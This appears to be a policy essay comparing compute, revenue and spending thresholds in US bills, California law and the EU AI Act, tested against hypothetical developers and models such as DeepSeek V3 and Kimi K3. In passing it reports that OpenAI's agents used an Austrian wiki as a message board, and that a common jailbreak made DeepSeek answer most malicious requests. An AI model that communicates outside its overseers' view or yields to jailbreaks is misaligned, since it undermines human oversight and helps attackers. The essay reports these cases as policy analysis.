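| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

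For the developers it covers, the bill is stricter than California's law in several ways. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The bill makes no exception for open-weight models. A company "deploys" a model by making it available for others to copy or modify, and releasing the weights of an existing closed model can count as a substantial modification that requires a new report.

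Developer B falls into the lowest tier. It has spent $2 billion in three years, twice the minimum for a large developer, but the large tier also requires revenue, and B has none. B would have to publish a report on its model and disclose incidents. The report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk that B made under its safety framework, but B would not have to write a framework, so that part of the report could be empty.

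This gap would close sooner than the one in California. Suppose B starts selling its model and earns $5 million a month. Its revenue passes $50 million in the eleventh month, and it becomes a large developer at the start of the twelfth if it has still spent at least $1 billion over the past three years. At that rate, $60 million a year, B would never reach California's $500 million threshold.

The public registry has the same weakness as New York's, because B's name would be missing during the period when officials and the public know least about the company. Large developers must file their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, pay a fee and renew the filing each year. The Under Secretary publishes a list of those who file. A company that operates a frontier model without a current filing faces a fine of $10,000 a day.

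The bill's emergency powers extend much further than its registry. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would also cover copies that people have fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models, and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. An order against the original model would therefore cover D's copy, but might not bind D, which has no dealings with the original developer. Officials would also have trouble finding D, because the registry doesn't list companies of its size.

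### Thresholds that officials can only raise

Section 3(f) of the bill requires the Under Secretary to set the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at the level that best includes the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and excludes others. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, changes in training costs, and inflation. But the section allows the Under Secretary only to increase the thresholds, and the review every two years is limited to whether an increase is warranted.

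Officials could therefore act on the second aim but not the first. At the two rates of efficiency gain cited earlier, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25 in two years. An official who then concluded that dangerous models had dropped below the threshold would have no power to lower it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office contains the same mismatch. It describes a power to increase the thresholds, "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk."

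The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from "a frontier developer's" work on "a frontier model", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot present catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, however dangerous it is. Under a literal reading, the first aim is always met, because the definition only counts developers that are already above the threshold.

There are reasonable arguments for a power to raise the threshold but not lower it. Companies just below the threshold can plan without worrying that an official will suddenly impose new duties, and many legislators prefer to make such decisions themselves. Raising the threshold also keeps the law from gradually covering ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But Congress legislates slowly. Even without granting a power to lower the threshold, the bill could require the Under Secretary to report to Congress when models below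 it become dangerous. An early version of California's law would have required similar reports from the state's attorney general.

The need for such a warning is greater because the bill would stop states from filling the gap. Section 9 bars them from imposing new duties on "artificial intelligence developers" covering catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from companies that only deploy one. The federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the bar on state duties has no minimum. A state probably could not require a short safety report from developers above 10^25 operations, even if no federal law required one.

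Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. A court might rely on that purpose, and on the word "frontier" in the headings, to read the clause more narrowly. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, and laws that protect children. Still, the simplest way to avoid the gap would be to limit the clause to developers who have duties under the bill.

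### Anthropic's draft and the argument over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

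Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, noting that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, roughly 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Smaller companies would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, a cost that well-funded laboratories could absorb more easily.

A threshold of 10^25 operations might worry start-ups because many could raise enough money to reach it. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. More start-ups will reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Sacks would have a strong point if compute were the only test.

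In the June policy proposal behind the October draft, Anthropic (2026) recommended duties for developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of that proposal into legislative language.

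Under those financial tests, a start-up that trained a $14 million model would have no duties until it earned or spent far more. The burden on small firms would be close to zero, so Sacks's objection would apply only to a bill that dropped or weakened the tests. His point about fixed costs is sound, but it supports a financial test, which a bill can combine with a low compute threshold.

The June proposal's lower compute threshold would add fewer new developers than it seems to, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can easily afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It would mostly add rich companies that have so far trained only mid-sized models. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggested that lawmakers might eventually want a threshold based on capabilities.

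Most criticism of the draft concerned the strength of its duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that outside evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to block a model first and go to court afterwards. The government did roughly this to Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

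Hashim also criticises the draft for overriding many state laws while giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. As with the FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to correct a gap. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

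A third bill, proposed by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, may matter more than the other two. In September, Semafor described it as the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not public then, though laboratories and advocacy groups were already commenting on it. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If its scope were defined by those threats, it might cover specialised models that the other two bills leave out.

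### Choosing between compute and money

The case for a revenue test is stronger than its effect on B suggests. Companies already calculate revenue for investors and tax authorities, and lying about it is a crime with or without an AI law. Revenue also gives some indication of how many people could be harmed if a model fails, since companies with large sales usually have many users. A company with revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors out of income, while a start-up has to take the money from its research.

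However, revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A revenue test misses developers funded by investors, donors or governments, and those that give their models away. A test of total revenue also counts income unrelated to AI. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue derived from AI, but a search company that uses AI to choose advertisements would then have to decide how much of its advertising income to count.

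A spending test is better at finding start-ups like B, but it is harder to check because companies can disagree about which salaries or chips count as AI development. It also misses anyone who gets a capable model cheaply through fine-tuning, distillation or better algorithms. Compute thresholds have similar gaps, but they cover a well-equipped laboratory that receives its computing power free.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists further options, including the number of users, the number of parameters and scores on standard tests. LawAI, in comments on a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, also favours compute as a first filter and recommends pairing it with other tools, such as exemptions, tiers and capability tests. Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but testers must first know that a model exists.

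Revenue and spending tests both belong to entity-based regulation, which selects companies and places duties on the whole organisation. One reason for this approach is that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its weights and what it lets unreleased models do. Entity-based rules can also cover small models distilled from a company's own larger ones. But they work only for organisations large enough to stand out, and they widen the gap around C, D and E if they replace a compute threshold entirely.

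A law's coverage depends on both the tests it uses and how it combines them. Adding a test that developers must also meet, as California does with revenue, can only narrow coverage, while adding an alternative test can only widen it. The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers developers with high compute, high revenue and high spending. Anthropic's June proposal covers those with high compute and either high revenue or high spending.

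The FRONTIER Act's revenue test does little for small companies. The large tier already excludes any developer that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, so the revenue test exempts only those that have spent at least that much and earned no more than $50 million. Even if a safety framework, an audit and registration cost such a company $10 million, that would be at most 1% of what it had spent on AI. Congress could remove the revenue test from the large tier without adding any developer that most people would call small.

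### How the federal rules treat the five developers

| Developer | Executive Order 14110, revoked | 2026 voluntary review | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: established laboratory | Reports required | Eligible | All duties, if it has spent $10 billion on AI in three years | Covered |
| B: start-up without revenue | Reports required | Eligible only if officials consider its model state of the art and a security risk | Basic duties | Covered only if it spends over $1 billion in a year |
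| C: foreign open-weight entrant | None | Excluded | None | None |
| D: small fine-tuner | Probably none | Probably excluded | Unclear | None |
| E: university biology laboratory | Possibly, under the biological threshold | Probably excluded | None | None |

B might also fall outside Anthropic's test. Its spending of $2 billion over three years averages about $670 million a year, below the $1 billion threshold. If it spent $300 million, $600 million and then $1.1 billion, the test would cover it in the third year. The FRONTIER Act's three-year window is a steadier measure of a fast-growing start-up's spending, and without its revenue test, the Act would cover B.

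D's status is less certain under the FRONTIER Act than under California's law, which refers to the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The federal bill covers whoever trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it counts the original training run in that quantity. On one reading, D became a frontier developer by adding 10^22 operations to a model already trained with 2 × 10^26. It would then have to publish a report and disclose incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to define a substantial modification, and that definition could determine whether thousands of small companies like D have any federal duties.

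## The EU AI Act's lower thresholds and power to designate models

The European Union's AI Act covers many more developers than any of the American laws. Its upper threshold is a tenth of California's, its lower threshold is a thousandth of California's, and neither depends on a developer's revenue or spending. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the upper threshold, which places the Act's heaviest duties on the model's developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the European rules also address more kinds of risk and harm than those of any US state.

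### Two levels of duty

The lower level covers general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this ability is hard to measure, the European Commission gave developers a simpler test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about this much compute. The threshold is only an indicator, so an unusually versatile model trained with less compute can still count.

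The upper level covers models with "systemic risk", which means risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, for instance with test results showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk. The duties continue to apply while officials consider the developer's challenge.

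| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model released as open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
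| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with very large numbers of users to get extra permission.

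The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open release. This is a reasonable argument for reducing paperwork, since anyone can examine the model, but a poor one for dropping the EU representative, because officials cannot learn whom to contact from published weights. The exemption leaves the Commission without a European contact for foreign developers of mid-sized open models, who are already hard to reach.

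### The one-third rule for modified models

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. It does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is again the indicator, and a modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

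Developer D fine-tuned a model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so its threshold is

(2 × 10^26) / 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP

D used 10^22 floating-point operations, about 1/6,700 of that amount, and has no duties as a model provider. If D could neither learn nor estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines would instead set the cutoff at a third of whichever general threshold applies to that model.

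| What D knows about the original model | Compute at which D becomes a provider | D's compute as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| It took 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^25 | 0.015% |
| Compute unknown, but the model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| Compute unknown, and the model is general-purpose without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 30% |

The last row could not apply to D's actual model, which is well above the systemic-risk threshold, but it shows that a firm of D's size would have no duties even in the strictest case. A company making a larger modification might. If it used 10^25 FLOP to modify D's original model, it would have all the systemic-risk duties unless it knew how much compute went into the original, in which case it would have none. Companies that make large modifications therefore have good reason to find out that figure.

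The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would penalise people for choosing a large model to adapt. But a relative threshold also allows the most compute for modifying the most powerful models before any duties apply. A company could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the Act's threshold for systemic risk, to modify D's original model and still stay below the one-third line. A start-up that trained its own model with a fifth of that compute would have the full set of duties.

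The rule can also leave a gap like the one in California. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the result is above 10^25, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only an indicator.

The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently reach one third, and say that above this level the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change. This implies that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications, at least in general terms. The company behind D's original model would then have to consider copies like D's in its risk assessment, but nobody would have to test D's copy itself.

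### Reaching models that nobody has notified

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the deadline may fall before training begins. The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. California's law does not require this estimate. However, the EU system still relies on developers to notify the Commission and report their compute honestly. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

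If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. It can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what officials should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. From six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

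Designation could correct some known failures of compute thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the threshold does not count computation done when people use a model. A system that tries a problem many times, or reasons about it at length, may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to do what would otherwise take 10^26. The Commission could designate such a model based on its test results.

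Among the criteria, user counts will understate the reach of an open-weight model, because people who download it and run it on their own computers do not register with its developer. The comparison with "the most advanced models" also shifts as the leading models improve, like "state of the art" in the American voluntary review. A small developer's model could therefore have abilities that counted as systemic risk a year earlier and still not qualify.

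Officials also have to notice a model before they can designate it. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model may deserve designation. The panel can download and test an open-weight model, but with a closed one it depends on public evidence or information the Commission obtains for it. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has opened a whistleblower channel. Another tool lets any person or company report a suspected violation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

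Once officials know who the provider is, they can demand documents and information, test the model, and order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. They can also fine the provider for a false or incomplete answer.

The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its thresholds. The EU power is meant to keep the thresholds in line with "the state of the art". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but growth in the largest training runs could lead officials to raise it.

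### The five developers in Europe

| Developer | Status if its model is on the EU market | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| A: established laboratory | Provider of a model with systemic risk | All |
| B: start-up without revenue | Provider of a model with systemic risk | All |
| C: foreign open-weight entrant | Provider of a general-purpose model | Copyright policy and data summary; also documentation and an EU representative if its licence is too restrictive |
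| D: small fine-tuner | Not a model provider | None for the model |
| E: university biology laboratory | Probably not a provider of a general-purpose model | None for the model |

The Act's treatment of B differs most from that of the American laws. B's model used 20 times the threshold compute, and its lack of revenue makes no difference. B could avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU. If B clearly excluded the EU but a European company built the model into a product there, that company would become the provider and might have to document a model it did not train.

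Wherever C is based, it becomes a provider when, as part of a commercial activity, it posts its weights where Europeans can download them. It doesn't have to notify anyone, because 3 × 10^24 FLOP is below the upper threshold. Unless the Commission designates its model, C's published data summary may be the only sign officials have that it is trying to comply.

E used 20 times the compute of the lower marker, but its model does not generate language or turn text into images, so it probably falls outside the general-purpose category, like the weather models mentioned earlier. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that officials may consider, but officials can designate only general-purpose models. The Commission also raised the lower marker after a consultation, because the models below it in the Commission's sample came from academic groups and other non-commercial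 developers that the Commission considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

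Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a data summary or had not answered informal questions. It also sent safety and security questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to others, because officials had already been in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a news agency's report that the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office.

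This is a promising way to use the powers, because a light duty that covers many developers helps officials find those who are not complying. Nearly every provider above 10^23 FLOP must publish a data summary, so officials can look for models that lack one and ask why. However, they still need to have heard of the developer, and the 30 companies may be a small part of the market. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above that level by May 2025, although one developer can have many models. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many are Chinese or small.

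Officials have since spent much of their effort on the largest laboratories. Cornelißen describes an incident report from OpenAI, whose agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the EU cybersecurity agency's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details about safety incidents, according to Uuk's newsletter. The AI Office has limited capacity for wider searches. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a later figure of about 40 for the office's safety unit. It also notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear how the law applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

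The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets. It is unclear whether it has done so yet, or how many notifications officials have received. Cornelißen's timeline of the first six weeks of enforcement includes no designations, and it is also unclear whether the Commission has made any since. The power to designate smaller models may prove valuable, but there is little evidence so far of how the Commission will use it.

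Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When overseeing signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must explain how they meet them, and can expect more requests for information. In 2025 PPC Land reported that Meta would not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

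A year later, Chinese model developers were also missing from a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Meanwhile, European companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, Huxiu reports. Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones, but the Commission may learn less about how they meet them.

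Later amendments seem to have left these rules intact. The main change, the AI Omnibus, postponed rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and for AI in regulated products until August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. In September 2026 Ansari still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

### The burden on small firms

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. At the chip prices used earlier for the American debate, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 and one of 10^25 about $14 million. Small companies can therefore reach the first threshold, and well-funded start-ups the second. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with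 a turnover of €10 million could be fined one and a half times that amount.

In response, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that most small firms adapt existing models and should not have all the duties of the original developer. The one-third rule puts this into practice. Small firms that train their own models with less than 10^25 FLOP have only documentation and copyright duties, and fewer if they release the model as open source. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises particular consideration for companies developing their first model with systemic risk.

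That is a good answer for fine-tuners and for developers at the lower level. It is less convincing for a start-up with a $14 million model, which must evaluate its risks, secure its hardware and report incidents under the same law as OpenAI, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is far enough behind the leaders. Maldonado recommends defining the top category by capabilities and says EU law already does this in part. The Commission could also raise the 10^25 threshold and designate dangerous models below it. This would spare some start-ups these duties, but fewer developers would have to notify, and a unit of about 40 people would have to find dangerous models below the threshold on its own.

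## DeepSeek and other new entrants below the thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its language model V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5 on a scale where 100 is the best result of the period. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*. At the time the US government had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but none with DeepSeek, which makes DeepSeek a good test of oversight that starts from a list of known laboratories.

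### V3 against each threshold

DeepSeek published enough information for outsiders to estimate V3's training compute. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that this stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the compute by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is close to the 4 × 10^14 assumed in the earlier cost estimates, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

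| Threshold | Where it applies | V3's compute compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois; the FRONTIER Act; the revoked Executive Order 14110 | About one-thirtieth |
| 10^25 | EU models with systemic risk; Anthropic's June proposal | About a third |
| 10^23 | EU general-purpose models | About 33 times as much |

V3 therefore puts DeepSeek in the same position as developer C. Only the EU's lower threshold covers the model, and because V3 was on the market before the EU's duties began, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply. Lowering the American thresholds to 10^25 would still not cover V3.

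### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the technical report, this covers only the final run, not earlier research or the trial runs used to compare designs, algorithms and data. Because the figure is based on chip rent, it also leaves out salaries.

The bills differ in which spending they count. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, set a $100 million minimum for the compute cost of a single model, and V3's final run cost about one-eighteenth of that. The FRONTIER Act sets a $1 billion minimum for a company's total AI spending over three years. To reach it, DeepSeek would need to have spent about 180 times the cost of V3's final run, and its published costs do not show whether it did.

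The answer would not change DeepSeek's duties, because the bill applies its spending test only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations.

### Who was already watching

Specialists knew about DeepSeek, and information about it was public, but no American law or agreement required the company to tell officials anything. V3's technical report, published a month before R1's release, cites several earlier DeepSeek papers and mentions the R1 models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a translated interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in November 2024. Epoch AI published an analysis of R1's training 11 days after the model came out.

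DeepSeek's V3 report gives compute and token counts, which California does not now require even the largest laboratories to publish. But the report has no section on dangerous capabilities, and officials could get safety information only by testing the models themselves.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model did better on almost all of them, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

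The gap in safeguards was much wider. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI released the results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that American AI "dominates", so its choice of emphasis calls for some caution. Still, a regulator who ranked developers by ability would put DeepSeek well down the list, even though its safeguards are among the weakest.

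Evaluators have since become much faster. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) a week later, before Moonshot released the weights. Officials can therefore learn a good deal about newcomers that have no duty to report, but only after a model becomes available to the public.

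### Kimi and Ergo

Newer open-weight models have moved closer to the thresholds, but developers have not always made the models' compute easy to estimate. Moonshot's technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), give token counts for two earlier Kimi models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, gives the active parameter count for K3. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, also gives the active parameter count for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026.

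| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | Above 10^25 if it used more than 16 trillion tokens |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | Unknown | Above 10^25 if it used more than 30 trillion tokens |

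If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, its training compute would be 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With K2.5's token count, it would be 1.9 × 10^25, above the threshold. Reaching the American thresholds of 10^26 would take about 160 trillion tokens, more than five times K2.5's count, so the main training run probably stayed below them.

K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, is harder to place relative to the thresholds. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training (reinforcement learning and other training after the main run). Without a figure for that extra compute, any estimate of the model's total training compute would be a guess.

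Ergo would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations in its main training run. If it stayed below that threshold, California would require no report on it, despite Amazon's size. If the voluntary federal review still excludes open-weight models, it would not cover Ergo either. A list of large technology companies would include Amazon but miss DeepSeek, and a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss both V3 and Ergo.

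### How far behind the open models are

Supporters of narrow coverage can reply that these models lag behind the leading ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time.

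K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release and 177 two days later. R1 had been 130 days behind.

For anyone preparing defences, 64 days is the more useful figure for Kimi, because the warning period ended when the weights came out. The true lag may be longer because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A government that receives reports on unreleased models could start preparing before the public knows about them, which is a good argument for watching the leading laboratories closely.

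Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model on its Cyber ECI, an index of performance on hacking tests, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

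The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be training, deliberately or by accident, on material that resembles the public questions.

Results from Amazon (2026) show how much models' relative performance can differ between public and private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private programming test, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable 78.7. Amazon designed the private test, and its own Ergo led the open models on it, but the reversal is too large to ignore. The DeepSWE result also shows that an open model can lag on average but match or beat the leading models at particular skills. If one of those skills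 were dangerous, monitoring only the leading models would give no warning of it.

### What a few months of warning can achieve

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues for testing the largest models first. Governments would test every model above a compute threshold for abilities that no model yet has, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If the tests found nothing, governments could raise the threshold. Testing every new model instead would take thousands of evaluations, most of them on harmless models, and would cost start-ups more than they could afford.

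That plan for noticing a new danger is persuasive, but the article deliberately sets aside what to do when the danger spreads to smaller models. AISI partly answers this by treating the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

How much organisations can fix depends on the kind of weakness. If they repaired half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, about 35% would still be exposed after three months and about 9% after seven. If repairing each half took two years instead, 92% would be exposed after three months and 82% after seven. These rates are invented, but real repair speeds also vary. A browser company can send out an update in days, while a hospital may keep an old machine for years.

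Attackers can exploit a software flaw even when developers fix it quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Government procedures are slower than these repairs. California will publish its summary of incidents once a year, and the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to define a "substantial modification". A danger found in a leading model could appear in open models before either process finished.

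Knowing about the danger also gives officials no control over the next developer's model. In the joint assessment of K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 completed a 32-step simulated break-in once in ten tries, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. Moonshot released the weights within days, as planned, so users can now remove whatever safeguards K3 has. The assessment helped defenders and was partly reassuring because K3 was well behind the leaders, but the evaluators had no power to delay the release.

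Two Chinese companies have voluntarily shown some restraint. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports.

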